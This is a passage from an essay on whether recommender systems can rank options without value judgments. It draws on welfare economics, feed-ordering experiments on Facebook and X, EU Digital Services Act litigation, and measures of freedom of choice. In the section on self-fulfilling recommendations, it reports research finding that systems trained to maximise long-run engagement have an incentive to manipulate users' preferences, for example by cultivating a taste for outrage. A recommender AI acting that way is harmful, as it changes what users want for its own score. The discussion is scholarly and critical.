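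This is why Khosrowi and Beck ask for a theory of *welfare-relevant* preferences, one that identifies which preferences bear on how well someone's life goes. They say that most research on recommenders has no such theory and instead refers vaguely to economic ideas that decades of work in the behavioural sciences and philosophy have since contradicted. They outline an interdisciplinary research programme to give recommender systems a coherent foundation in the theory of welfare.

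*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) proposes a test that could give the newcomer's app a more explicit foundation. The system would recommend an outing only if going would leave the user better off than their next-best alternative, after accounting for the journey, which they have to make whether or not the evening is any good. Suppose the pub quiz is worth 8 to the newcomer, the trip across the city reduces that by 3, and ringing an old friend from the sofa is worth 6. A system that ranks venues might well put the quiz first, but one that applies the welfare test would recommend nothing, because 8 − 3 = 5, which is less than 6.

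That is an improvement, and few engagement-based systems would advise someone to stay at home. But somebody has to decide what the 8 measures. It could be how much the newcomer will enjoy going, how much they want to go now, or how glad they will be next month that they went. These can differ, and choosing between them means choosing between theories of well-being. If Khosrowi and Beck's programme succeeds, designers will have a better defence of their systems, but that defence will openly include a theory of the good.

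A more cautious defender can treat people's preferences as evidence of what is good for them, since people usually know a good deal about what suits them. This version doesn't assume that welfare *consists in* getting what one wants, and it explains why the mistaken belief about the price matters. But it does require a view about when people are reliable judges. Most of us would trust a newcomer's preference about boxing more if they had boxed before, and would put less trust in their preference for a fifth hour of video at 2 a.m. A designer who says that somebody judges badly at 2 a.m. needs at least a rough idea of what that person is getting wrong.

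### "As judged by themselves"

The obvious fix is to serve people's reflective preferences, the ones they hold after consideration, instead of the ones implied by their taps and swipes. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a well-known standard of this kind in *Nudge* (2008). They argued that whoever arranges other people's choices should aim to make them better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein has since applied this test to AI "choice engines". Under it, the newcomer's app would recommend the choir only if the newcomer would agree that joining was a good idea.

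The standard works well in many cases. Someone who asks for directions to the station wants to get there, and a map that shows the quickest route helps them by their own judgment. The standard also seems to fit the people who set limits on their phones.

Many such repairs assume that people have true preferences which their mistakes conceal. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise this assumption in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. Behavioural research had found that people's choices depend on context in ways that standard economics ruled out. A common response was to treat these deviations as mistakes and reconstruct the preferences people would have acted on if they had reasoned correctly. Infante and colleagues object that this treats a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, when there may be no such agent and so no true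 preferences to recover.

Suppose the newcomer picks the choir when the app lists the choir first, and the boxing gym when it lists the gym first. To find out what they really prefer, a designer imagines them without their failings, with unlimited attention, perfect self-control and exact knowledge of what each evening would be like. This description doesn't determine which activity they would choose. Finding singing more attractive just after somebody has mentioned it isn't an error of reasoning, so correcting every error of reasoning need not produce an answer.

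The simplest of several good replies is that designers can identify some mistakes without knowing anyone's true preferences. If the newcomer booked the class because they thought it was free, and would cancel on learning the price, they made a factual mistake, which the designer can establish by telling them the price. This avoids the circularity of defining mistakes as choices that conflict with true preferences, and true preferences as the ones behind choices that aren't mistaken. It also doesn't require an inner rational agent. But correcting factual mistakes leaves a lot undecided, because a newcomer with all the facts may still waver between the choir and the gym.

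Some economists try to separate the attitudes that matter for welfare from the rest by looking for errors of deliberation. In *What preferences for behavioral welfare economics?*, Grüne-Yanoff (2022) accepts that they need a richer concept of preference to do this, and he thinks an account based on dispositions and the functions they serve is not enough. A platform that stores only dispositions to click and watch would therefore lack the right kind of information, however much it collected.

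Edelman wants to go beyond revealed preference without imposing "better values" on people. He suggests that people do know best and have wise values, but that their choices aren't conclusive evidence of those values. He proposes collecting information about the values directly and using it in welfare calculations.

Another possible reply is that people may create their reflective preferences by reflecting, rather than recover ones they already had. Brown describes an unhappy lawyer who discovers that she wants to be a painter only when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself practising law. The wish may not have existed until then, but it is still hers. An app could do something similar by asking the newcomer whether they would rather meet people or learn something. This seems to me the best answer to Infante and colleagues' objection, but it means that the question helps shape the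 preference. Choosing to ask about friends and skills, and never about solitude or prayer, involves a judgment about which considerations deserve attention.

Even when people say clearly what they want, their choices may need correcting by some other standard. Milli and colleagues had each participant rate about twenty tweets, then made a new list of the ten that the participant most wanted. This list contained less anger and less partisan material than the engagement ranking. But nearly all the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The researchers warn that they had few tweets to choose from, and that the engagement ranking had selected about half of them. With a larger pool, people might have welcomed civil posts from opponents.

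The researchers also tried a version in which, when a participant had rated two tweets equally, the list favoured the one without hostility to the other side instead of picking at random. This greatly reduced hostile content and avoided the increase in posts from the reader's own side. It may well be a better feed, but the participants hadn't asked for that tie-break. The researchers added it because they thought hostility between political groups was bad.

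### When a recommendation makes itself true

The assumption that platforms find preferences rather than create them is safest where people already know what they want. Someone who wants a quiet room near the station still wants one, wherever the website lists it. In Ursu's hotel study, a low position on the list didn't make people think less of a hotel.

People's taste in music, or at least their choice of it, is more easily influenced. In the MusicLab experiment, which Lerman describes, participants listened to songs by unknown artists, ranked by how often earlier participants had downloaded them. A few songs came to dominate, but which ones varied widely between groups that had started under identical conditions. A song's quality, as measured in a control condition, was a poor predictor of its popularity. Those downloads would have given a system that learned from them seemingly strong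 evidence of what people like, but much of that evidence was a result of the order of the list.

That result shows a change in behaviour, but not necessarily in anyone's preferences. Preferences can change too. A newcomer who joins a choir only because an app suggested it may love singing ten weeks later. The app's prediction that they would enjoy it has then come true, partly because the app made that prediction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) uses the term *performative prediction* for predictions that influence or cause the outcomes they forecast. An accurate prediction doesn't show whether the app discovered a love of singing or produced it, because the app's records would look the same either way. This is a problem for the standard defence, because if the app helped to create the preference, the company can't say that the user supplied all the values.

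Nobody needs to intend such changes. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) argues that systems trained to maximise results over a long period have an incentive to manipulate what users want. If people with a taste for outrage are easier to keep on a site than people with varied interests, a system can improve its score by giving more users a taste for outrage. Training the system to maximise only the next click removes that incentive, but the paper notes that systems trained this way can still cause undesirable shifts. The paper aims to build capable systems that avoid these shifts, so someone must decide which shifts are undesirable.

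That is harder than it sounds. Suppose the newcomer would rate an evening at the choir or the quiz as follows, out of 10:

| | Choir | Pub quiz |
|---|---|---|
| On arrival in the city | 4 | 6 |
| After ten weeks at the choir | 9 | 4 |
| After ten weeks at the quiz | 3 | 8 |

If the app goes by what the newcomer wanted on arrival, it should suggest the quiz. But a rule that always defers to earlier preferences would count against almost everything people learn to love. If the app goes by what the newcomer will want later, either suggestion would be right, because the newcomer will come to prefer whichever activity they join. The choir and the quiz can't be ranked just by comparing a 9 with an 8, because someone who has learned to expect very little might give every evening a 9, and nobody would call that an improvement. Relying on later approval would also justify any manipulation that changed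 people's preferences thoroughly enough.

Another possible standard is what the newcomer would have come to want without the app. This protects somewhat against manipulation, because the app can't change the standard by changing the person. But a welcome change would count as a loss whenever it depended on the app. The standard also gives special authority to whatever would have influenced the newcomer instead, such as a colleague who boxes or a rival app.

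Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue that tracing what caused a shift in someone's preferences can't show whether the shift was welcome, and that a system also has to learn people's meta-preferences, which are their preferences about their own preferences. Such a system would recognize someone who enjoys outrage but wishes they didn't. But meta-preferences may change along with other preferences. After ten weeks, someone who joined a choir may be glad to have become a person who sings, while someone who took up quizzes instead may be just as glad that they didn't.

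The literature on performative prediction contains a similar disagreement. *When Predictions Shape Reality* reports that Khosrowi has contrasted a "mitigation" view of a prediction's influence with an "appraisal" view, which allows that the influence may be good, and finds neither satisfactory. A recommender can hardly remove its influence, since people go to it for suggestions, and appraising that influence requires a standard.

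The standard could concern only how a preference changed. A change would be acceptable if it came about through experience and honest information, and unacceptable if it depended on deceit or compulsion. Nobody would have to rank choirs above quizzes, and the rule would exclude much of what people dislike about feeds. But it wouldn't settle which of the changes in the table's last two rows to favor. The app could bring about either one honestly, by making a suggestion and letting the newcomer try it, and it still has to put something first.

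### Less presumptuous than what?

A defender of preferences can grant most of this and still make a strong case that the alternatives are worse. Somebody has to pick five activities out of 200. If the app doesn't go by what the newcomer wants, it will go by what somebody else, who has probably never met them, thinks they should want. The newcomer knows that they have a bad knee, that they spend all day talking to people and that they sang in a choir for years and hated it. Their clicks and attendance reflect this knowledge, though imperfectly, while an editor working from a theory of the good life has none of it.

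Relying on preferences also makes errors easier to correct. If an app wrongly concludes that the newcomer likes singing, they will stop going and the app can learn from that. An editor who believes singing is good for lonely people might take the same absence to mean the newcomer needs more encouragement.

These are good reasons to give people's preferences a great deal of weight, but designers still have to make judgments, as a decision at Meta illustrates. Experts hired by the company had said that Instagram's "beauty filters" contributed to body-image issues among girls. According to Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026), Zuckerberg called removing the filters "paternalistic" and testified that Meta let people use them but decided not to recommend them.

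Meta's compromise of keeping the filters available but no longer recommending them needs two separate justifications. Respect for what people want is a reason to keep the filters available, but not a reason to stop recommending them to people who would happily use them. Meta needed another reason for that, such as the possibility that the filters were bad for users. The objection of paternalism is strongest when someone takes an option away, but a recommender that leaves everything available still has to decide what to promote.

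Preferences may also fail to determine which option to give people, because people may like two options equally. Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers compared an engagement-based feed and a newest-first feed with a third that reduced the influence of extreme users. They analysed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants weekly. The third feed cut people's exposure to toxic content while preserving their enjoyment of the platform. If people enjoy two feeds equally, their enjoyment can't be the reason for choosing one over the other. Here the researchers' reason was that the third feed was less toxic.

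When people's preferences conflict, someone also has to combine them. Economists and philosophers study how to do this in social choice theory, and Stray and colleagues think recommender designers should learn from it. But they add that designers still have to make consequential normative choices, such as what people get to vote on. For example, the residents who rate the newcomer's 200 activities don't vote on whether to add an unticketed walk by the river.

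Another version of the reply about presumption is that the app should follow the newcomer's wishes because it is their life, whether or not they end up better off. A waiter who brings the fish a customer ordered needs no theory of well-being, and neither does an app asked to find boxing gyms within two miles. But the newcomer has asked only for ideas for their evenings, and may never have thought about choirs, quizzes or Portuguese. The app can follow their wishes about price and distance, but they don't yet have a preference among the activities that remain.

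## Is there a neutral way to order options?

The app could take the activities that match the newcomer's price and distance preferences and sort them by a rule that ignores how good they are. Critics of engagement ranking often ask platforms to return to showing the newest post first. Ordering by popularity, alphabet, price or chance has a similar appeal.

Suppose six activities are left, and the one at the top of the list will get most of the attention.

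| Activity | Joined the app | Attendance last month | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aces Boxing | 8 months ago | 90 | £9 |
| Film club | Yesterday | 12 | £5 |
| Food bank shift | 2 years ago | 35 | Free |
| Portuguese class | 3 months ago | 20 | £14 |
| Pub quiz | 5 months ago | 180 | £2 |
| Riverside Choir | 6 years ago | 60 | £3 |

The film club comes first if the app sorts by newest, the pub quiz if it sorts by popularity, Aces Boxing if it sorts alphabetically, and the food bank if it sorts by lowest price. The choir and the Portuguese class can come first only if the app shuffles the list, which gives each a one in six chance.

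### What each rule rewards

Sorting by newest first rewards frequent posting. If one account posts twenty times a day and nine others post once each, someone who follows all ten gets 20 of their 29 daily posts, or 69%, from the first account. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* criticizes chronological feeds for this reason, since they don't penalize hyperactive attention seekers. On the app, the film club could stay at the top by deleting its entry every night and listing itself again in the morning, while the choir would be at the bottom because it has lasted six years. Sorting by newest makes sense for news, which goes stale, but that is a judgment about what readers need, and it doesn't apply to choirs.

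Ordering by popularity favours events that already have an audience and a large enough room. A film club with twelve seats can't reach the top of the list, however much its members enjoy it. Organisers can inflate their attendance figures, and even accurate figures partly reflect how earlier lists ranked the events, as download counts did for songs in the MusicLab experiment. The usual defence is that crowds know something about quality, but this relies on a judgment about what makes an event worth attending.

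Alphabetical order is the easiest of the five rules to exploit, though it seems to involve the least judgment. Firms used to call themselves "AAA" to come first in the telephone directory. California has long ordered candidates on its ballots by a randomly drawn alphabet, which let Daniel Ho and Kosuke Imai (2008) measure the effect of being listed first. In general elections it helped mainly minor-party candidates and those standing for nonpartisan offices, while in primaries it helped candidates of every kind. Being listed first seems to matter most when voters lack other information, such as a party label. The newcomer, who knows nothing about any of the six activities, is in a similar situation. Alphabetical order mainly helps people who already know the name they are looking for.

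Sorting by lowest price has the best claim to serve the user, since almost everyone would rather pay less for the same thing. It works less well when the options differ, and sellers can lower the listed price and recover the money elsewhere. Glenn Ellison and Sara Fisher Ellison (2009) studied a price-comparison site for computer parts, where sellers attracted shoppers with cheap, low-quality memory modules and then persuaded many of them to buy better ones. Aces Boxing could similarly offer a free first class and then charge a joining fee. Someone also has to decide which costs to count in the price. If the newcomer would spend £12 on drinks at the quiz, their evening there costs as much as the Portuguese class.

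Random order gives no organiser an advantage for being new, large or cheap, or for having a name that comes early in the alphabet. An organiser can still improve its chances by entering several times, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the operator redrew the order until it got one it liked.

A company could adopt any of these rules without wanting any activity to do better than the others, so all of them can be neutral in aim, though not necessarily in effect.

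### The school cafeteria

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein begin *Nudge* with Carolyn, an imaginary director of school food services, who discovers that the order of the food changes what children eat. She could arrange it to make the children best off, order it at random, try to get them to pick what they would have picked on their own, favour the suppliers who offer the largest bribes, or maximise profits.

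Carolyn can't find a neutral order by reproducing the children's own choices, because what they choose depends on where the food is. She could arrange the food at random, but children at some schools would then end up with less healthy lunches than children at others. Thaler and Sunstein conclude that Carolyn can't avoid influencing what the children eat, so it makes no sense to object to her policy merely because it influences them. They think she should use that influence to make the children better off.

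Critics accept that the food must go somewhere but dispute what follows from that. Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argue in *To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010) that even if something will always influence people's choices, such influence differs importantly from one person deliberately shaping another's choices. If Carolyn puts dishes out in the order the kitchen finishes them, she affects what people eat without trying to.

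Someone who intends a result will keep adjusting the arrangement until they get it. If the children learn to walk past the carrots, Carolyn will move the carrots again if she wants the children to eat them, but not if she is following the kitchen's order. The children can also learn the kitchen's order and allow for it. This is a good reason to prefer a newest-first feed to one ranked by engagement. Stopping at angry posts one night won't make a newest-first feed show more of them the next, and anyone can understand how it works.

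But an argument about intentions can establish only neutrality of aim. Suppose Carolyn sets out dishes in the order the kitchen finishes them, the cakes are always first, and she knows that children eat more cake as a result. If a parent asked why she kept that order, it wouldn't be enough to say that the cakes were ready first. She would have to say either that the extra cake does little harm or that it matters less than something else, such as not meddling with children's choices. Both answers involve value judgments, although the second may well be a good answer.

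### The dispute over search results

In 2000, Lucas Introna and Helen Nissenbaum charged that search engines dictate "systematic prominence for some sites" and "systematic invisibility for others" (quoted in Rieder, Gordon and Sileno, *Mapping Value(s) in AI*, 2023).

About ten years later, companies whose sites had dropped in Google's results began to call for "search neutrality". The legal scholar James Grimmelmann responded in *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality* (2010), which examined eight principles that might define it and found none of them adequate. Treating all websites equally can't be the aim, because people use a search engine so that it will put some sites above others. Grimmelmann thought it was better to ask whether the results helped users find what they were looking for. A rule that protected websites' rankings could easily make the results worse for users.

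Grimmelmann's argument is compatible with Introna and Nissenbaum's, because a ranking can make sites invisible, with serious consequences for public life, even if no neutral ranking exists. But his argument means that a critic of one ranking has to defend another, rather than just ask for the ranking to stop.

Relevance works as a standard when someone searches for a swimming pool's opening hours, but it doesn't help order the options when someone asks what to do on Thursday evenings, because all six activities in the table are relevant.

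Economists and lawyers still need some baseline for detecting bias. Franck and Peitz (2026), in *Recommendation Power*, use an "independent-advice benchmark" and list fifteen other objectives that might lead a platform to depart from it. Such a baseline can expose an app that puts the boxing gym first because the gym pays commission. But an adviser without that conflict of interest must still judge what would suit the newcomer.

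### Putting feeds back in order of time

Andrew Guess and colleagues ran the best-known test of newest-first ordering with Meta during the 2020 US presidential election and published the results in *Science* in 2023. According to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users agreed to take part. For three months, from late September to late December, some randomly chosen participants saw the newest posts first, while the others kept the platform's usual ranking.

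People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on the platforms and interacted less with what they saw. They spent some of that time on competing platforms instead. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that time on TikTok rose 36%, or about 2.2 hours over the whole study, and time on YouTube rose 20%, or about 5.6 hours.

On Facebook, the chronological feed cut the share of uncivil content by almost half but increased the share from untrustworthy sources by more than two thirds. It also showed less content from sources that shared the user's politics (48.1%, against 53.7%) and slightly less from sources on the other side (18.7%, against 20.7%). After three months, the groups did not differ significantly in polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

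Meta was changing the usual ranking while the researchers were using it as their comparison. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, report that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed around the election, designed to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. In separate data from Meta, they found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24%. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the full 24% drop applied to their experiment, the share would have been only about 22% lower without the emergency changes. This estimate is rough because the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently and covered different dates, but it shows how much a result about "the algorithm" can depend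 on when researchers test it.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran a later experiment without X's cooperation (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). They randomly assigned active American users of X to the chronological or the algorithmic feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. At the start, 76% were using the algorithmic feed, the default, and 24% had switched to the chronological one, so the researchers could study the effects of turning the algorithm on as well as off.

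Among about 1,200 people who had been using X's chronological feed, moving to the algorithmic feed increased engagement with X by 0.14 standard deviations. It also made people more conservative on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. For example, 25.2% of those moved to the algorithmic feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Party allegiance and hostility between parties didn't change. Turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on political attitudes, and engagement fell by only 0.06 standard deviations, which could have been chance.

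Browser data from several hundred participants suggest a reason for the asymmetry. The algorithm showed people more posts by conservative political activists, and some people began to follow those accounts. Because they kept following them, the posts would also keep appearing in a chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the people who originally chose the chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the survey didn't measure.

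### Why neither feed is the baseline

In both experiments, each way of ordering posts helped some sources and hurt others, so none was neutral in effect. Attitudes on Facebook didn't change, but that isn't evidence of neutrality, because the feeds still gave different publishers very different audiences.

Sorting a feed by time favours accounts that post often, such as newsrooms, which post all day. On X, news organisations wrote 26.7% of the posts in the chronological feed and 11.3% of those in the algorithmic feed. Gauthier and colleagues say that the algorithm demotes news, which takes the chronological feed as the baseline. If the algorithmic feed is the baseline instead, sorting by time more than doubles the share of posts from news organisations. The experiment measures the difference between the two feeds but doesn't establish which has the right amount of news.

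A chronological feed also depends on earlier recommendations. Gauthier and colleagues studied people who had started on the chronological feed. At the end of the study, those who had then spent seven weeks with the algorithm had 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who had never left. Sorting by time can't remove that influence, because the algorithm affected which accounts they follow. Iyer notes a related problem with the Facebook study. The participants' friends were still using the ranked feed, which could affect what those friends shared with people whose own feeds were chronological.

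Time and engagement are two of many possible ways to order posts. Scimex's *Tweaking the feed on X can change our political polarisation* describes another experiment on X, in which researchers moved posts expressing hostility to political opponents or to democracy up or down people's feeds. Seeing fewer of these posts made people feel warmer towards the other party, by more than 2 points on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them feel colder by a similar amount. Counting time and engagement, that makes at least four ways to order posts, each with different results.

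One could choose between orderings by how evenly they spread attention. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a chronological feed and found that users' attention spread more evenly across the accounts they already followed. Engagement fell on average, although it rose in about a third of the months. An even spread helps small accounts, but it helps readers only if those accounts are worth reading.

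### Europe's right to a feed without profiling

European law lets people avoid personalised ranking on some services, but it doesn't require any ranking to be neutral. Article 38 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires very large platforms and search engines to provide at least one option for each recommender system that is "not based on profiling", but doesn't specify how that option should order things. Newest first would qualify, and it seems that most popular first or alphabetical order would too, as long as the platform didn't build the list from a profile of the user.

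Most of the litigation has been about how easily people can find this option and keep it. Meta offered a chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram, but according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the option wasn't prominently displayed and closing the app reset it to the profiled feed. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued, and in October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach and to remember users' choices. The court reasoned that having to choose again each time leads to "choice fatigue and an infringement of users' autonomy" (quoted in Fabbri, 2026, *Ineffective by design*).

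Meta appealed but dropped its main objections to the finding that it had broken the law, saying it would pursue them in separate proceedings. In *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order in March and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. By August Meta appeared to be complying with every part of the order, according to Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026), though the company had taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court.

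The courts relied on the view that people should be able to refuse profiling and have that refusal last, which didn't require a theory of which posts are good for people. That is also a value judgment, but it concerns who decides. In the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), Europe's data protection regulators tell platforms to present the options equally and not to nudge people towards the one based on profiling. But as in the cafeteria, one of the feeds has to be on when new users first open an app, unless it makes them choose before showing them anything. On X, where the algorithmic feed was the default, three quarters of the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' study were using it. Fabbri asks whether people will use the controls that the law gives them.

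Other parts of the same law do require judgments about content. In November 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced the risk of "rabbit holes" in its For You feed. The Commission was concerned about runs of similar videos on subjects such as sadness, isolation and body image (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). It relied on the Act's duties to assess and mitigate risks, not on Article 38. To object to a run of sad videos but not to a run of cookery videos, a regulator needs a view about what is bad for people.

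### Is a lottery an exception?

A lottery is the best candidate for a way to select options without judging their value. If the app draws five of its 200 activities at random, each has a 2.5% chance of appearing. If the choir appears and the quiz doesn't, the reason is chance, and the company doesn't have to claim that the choir is better.

Somebody still has to decide what counts as a separate entry in the draw, which means deciding which differences between options matter. The app could accept whatever anyone submits, but then the boxing gym could replace its single entry with one for each of its twelve weekly classes. With 211 entries now in the draw, the gym would have a 26% chance of getting at least one of the five places, while the choir's chance would fall to 2.4%. The company could stop this by allowing one entry per organiser, but a community centre that runs thirty different classes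 would then have the same chance as someone who holds a single whisky tasting.

The company must also decide what to keep out. Few people would object if it excluded illegal events and fake listings. Harder cases include a casino night, a recruitment evening for a strict religious group and a boxing class where several beginners have been injured. The app can leave out the boxing on the newcomer's instructions if they have mentioned a bad knee and asked to avoid hard exercise. But leaving out the casino because gambling is bad for lonely people means making the judgment that the lottery was supposed to avoid.

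Suppose the company keeps its entry rules minimal and admits every real, legal and affordable activity, with one entry per organiser. A random draw is then an exception to the claim that every selection involves ranking the options. Nobody has ranked the choir against the quiz, so an organiser who loses has no reason to complain of favouritism. Schools use lotteries for the same reason when too many children apply.

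But the newcomer, not the organisers, asked for help. Treating the organisers fairly may do little for the newcomer, and random order can leave the user worse off, as it did in Greminger's hotel simulations. To justify the lottery to the newcomer, the company would have to say that it had no reason to expect one activity to suit them better than another, or that it had a good reason not to use what it knew. The first answer may be true on the day the app opens. After a year, the company might know that most newcomers who went to the quiz were glad they had gone, and that most who went to the film club regretted it. If it still gave the two equal chances, it would be treating fairness between organisers as more important than the newcomer's evening.

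## Can a varied set of options be chosen without valuing the options?

A company that doesn't want to judge activities could make its five suggestions as varied as possible instead of drawing lots. It would only have to claim that a choir and a boxing gym give the newcomer more choice than two choirs do, not that the choir is better than the boxing gym.

Economists have spent more than three decades trying to define "more choice". They usually apply the term to the available set, such as the goods someone can afford, while a curator changes only the presented set. But the newcomer will probably pick from the five activities they see, so a theory of which sets offer more choice should help the app decide which five to show.

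### Counting options

*On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (Pattanaik and Xu, 1990) starts from three axioms that seem hard to dispute. In the notation used here, A ≽ B means that set A offers at least as much freedom of choice as set B, A ≻ B means that A offers more, and A ~ B means that they offer the same amount.

1. Sets with one option offer equal freedom: {x} ~ {y}. Someone with a single option has no choice, whatever the option is.
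2. Two options offer more freedom than one: {x, y} ≻ {x}.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets leaves their ranking unchanged. If x is in neither A nor B, then A ≽ B if and only if A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x}.

Together these axioms imply that sets are ranked by how many options they contain. For example, {choir, quiz} must offer the same freedom as {gym, film club}. The first axiom gives {choir} ~ {gym}, and by the third, adding the quiz to both gives {choir, quiz} ~ {gym, quiz}. The first axiom also gives {quiz} ~ {film club}, and adding the gym to both gives {gym, quiz} ~ {gym, film club}. Both pairs therefore offer the same freedom as {gym, quiz}, and so as each other.

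The same steps work for any finite set. Replacing one option with another never changes the amount of freedom, and a series of replacements can turn any set into any other of the same size. Adding an option always increases freedom. The second axiom gives {choir, quiz} ≻ {choir}, and adding the same further options to both sets, such as the film club and the gym, preserves this ranking. So A ≽ B exactly when A contains at least as many options as B.

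This doesn't help an app that always shows five activities, because all 2.5 billion or so possible sets of five, including a set of five choirs, would count as offering the same freedom.

Pattanaik and Xu didn't recommend their rule, which they called the "naive principle of simply counting the number of available options", and they used a transport example to show its flaw. By the first axiom, someone who can travel only by train has as little freedom as someone who can travel only in a red car. If both also get a blue car, the third axiom makes {train, blue car} equal to {red car, blue car}, even though the first person can now choose how to travel and the second can choose only a colour. According to van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, Pattanaik and Xu saw their result as a sort of impossibility theorem and thought the third axiom should be dropped because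 it ignores how much a new option resembles the old ones.

According to *On Preference, Freedom and Diversity* (Peragine and Romero-Medina, 2001), Amartya Sen thought the mistake was instead to treat the extent of people's freedom as separate from their preferences. If Sen is right, a curator can't widen choice without asking what people value. Van Hees replies that preferences affect how valuable someone's freedom is, but not how much of it they have.

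Ordinary usage gives van Hees some support. *Freedom Counts* (Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 4,902 people in ten countries, asking them to compare sets of options when choosing a hospital. Most people judged freedom of choice by the size of the set, although the study counted a rule that ignored near-duplicates as size-based. When people judged which set was better overall, their answers varied more and depended mainly on the quality of the options. A newcomer might likewise agree that ten dull evenings offer more freedom than five good ones, and still ask for the five good ones. Respondents also gave freedom some weight for its own sake. In 48% of the cases where someone thought one set offered more freedom but no better option, they still preferred that set.

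### Counting kinds of option

The obvious fix is to count kinds of option. In a 2000 paper, the same two economists sorted options into groups whose members are all similar to one another, and ranked each set by the smallest number of groups needed to hold it. A red car and a blue car fit into one group, so {red car, blue car} scores 1 and {train, blue car} scores 2. *Similarity of Options and the Measurement of Diversity* (Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu, 2002) sets out the theorem behind this rule. The theorem keeps the first axiom, replaces the other two with conditions that account for similarity, and shows that counting groups is the only ranking that satisfies all of them.

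Similar options don't always fall into neat groups. A choir resembles a singing lesson because both involve singing, and a singing lesson resembles a Portuguese class because both have a teacher, but the choir and the Portuguese class have little in common. The three activities need two groups, but so do the choir and the Portuguese class alone, so the singing lesson adds no variety.

The rule also ignores degrees of similarity and treats any two options as either similar or not. Van Hees objects that if a blue train and a red bus count as dissimilar, then under the rule they offer as much choice as a blue train and a glass of red wine.

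Bossert and colleagues describe a finer measure, which uses a numerical distance between each pair of options. The calculation removes the option closest to any other, records that distance, and repeats until one option remains. The set's diversity is the sum of the recorded distances. Suppose the app has picked the choir and the gym, which are 6 units apart, and is considering a third activity.

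| Third activity | Distance from choir | Distance from gym | Diversity of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gospel choir | 1 | 5 | 1 + 6 = 7 |
| Pub quiz | 4 | 5 | 4 + 6 = 10 |

In both rows the third activity is removed first, because it ties with the gospel choir for the smallest distance and its other distance is shorter than the choir's. The choir adds only 1 to the set's diversity and the quiz adds 4, which seems about right.

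But it is unclear where such numbers could come from. Bervoets and Gravel (2006), in *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity*, doubt that they exist even in biology. Most biologists would agree that a chimpanzee differs more from a bee than a trout does from a salmon, but few would say that it differs exactly twice as much. Bervoets and Gravel therefore use only the order of the differences, and rank sets by their two most dissimilar members. They acknowledge that if walking and taking the train are the most dissimilar ways to travel, someone who can only walk or take the train counts as having as varied a choice as someone who can also drive or cycle. Van Hees similarly criticizes earlier measures based on extremes, under which people who may express only the most left-wing and most right-wing opinions have as much freedom of speech as people who may also express everything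 in between.

Each of these measures requires someone to decide which options are similar. Bossert and colleagues treat this as a matter of "objective judgment or social norms", not individual opinion. They suggest comparing political parties on important issues such as tax, education, the environment and defence. Two parties that agreed on all of these but disagreed about abortion would count as similar unless someone added abortion to the list. The app has the same difficulty. A newcomer looking for somewhere to worship may see a choir, a gym and a quiz as much the same, since all are secular ways to spend an evening.

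The app could ask newcomers which differences matter to them. That would let the right people decide, but many of them would need to see some activities before they could answer.

Sen's diagnosis suggests combining similarity with preferences, but the result can depend on which is applied first. Suppose the app offers two choirs and a quiz, and the newcomer likes the first choir best, the second choir next and the quiz least. Peragine and Romero-Medina propose two rankings. One picks out the options the person likes best and then counts the groups they fall into. Only the first choir is left, so the score is 1. The other sorts the options into groups and then counts the best in each. This adds the quiz and raises the score to 2, even though the newcomer would rather sing.

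### The ugly duckling

An engineer cannot avoid deciding which similarities matter by counting every property that two activities share. Satosi Watanabe's "theorem of the ugly duckling" shows why. As Blumson states it in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, the theorem implies that every pair of different things shares the same number of predicates, which are descriptions that are true of some things and false of others.

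Suppose the only activities are a choir, a gospel choir and a boxing gym, and count descriptions that fit the same activities as one predicate. Each predicate either fits or doesn't fit each activity, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 predicates. The choir and the gospel choir share exactly two of them, one that fits only those two ("is a choir") and one that fits all three activities. The choir and the boxing gym also share exactly two, one that fits only those two ("is not the gospel choir") and the one that fits all three. If all predicates count equally, the choir is therefore as similar to the boxing gym as it is to the gospel choir.

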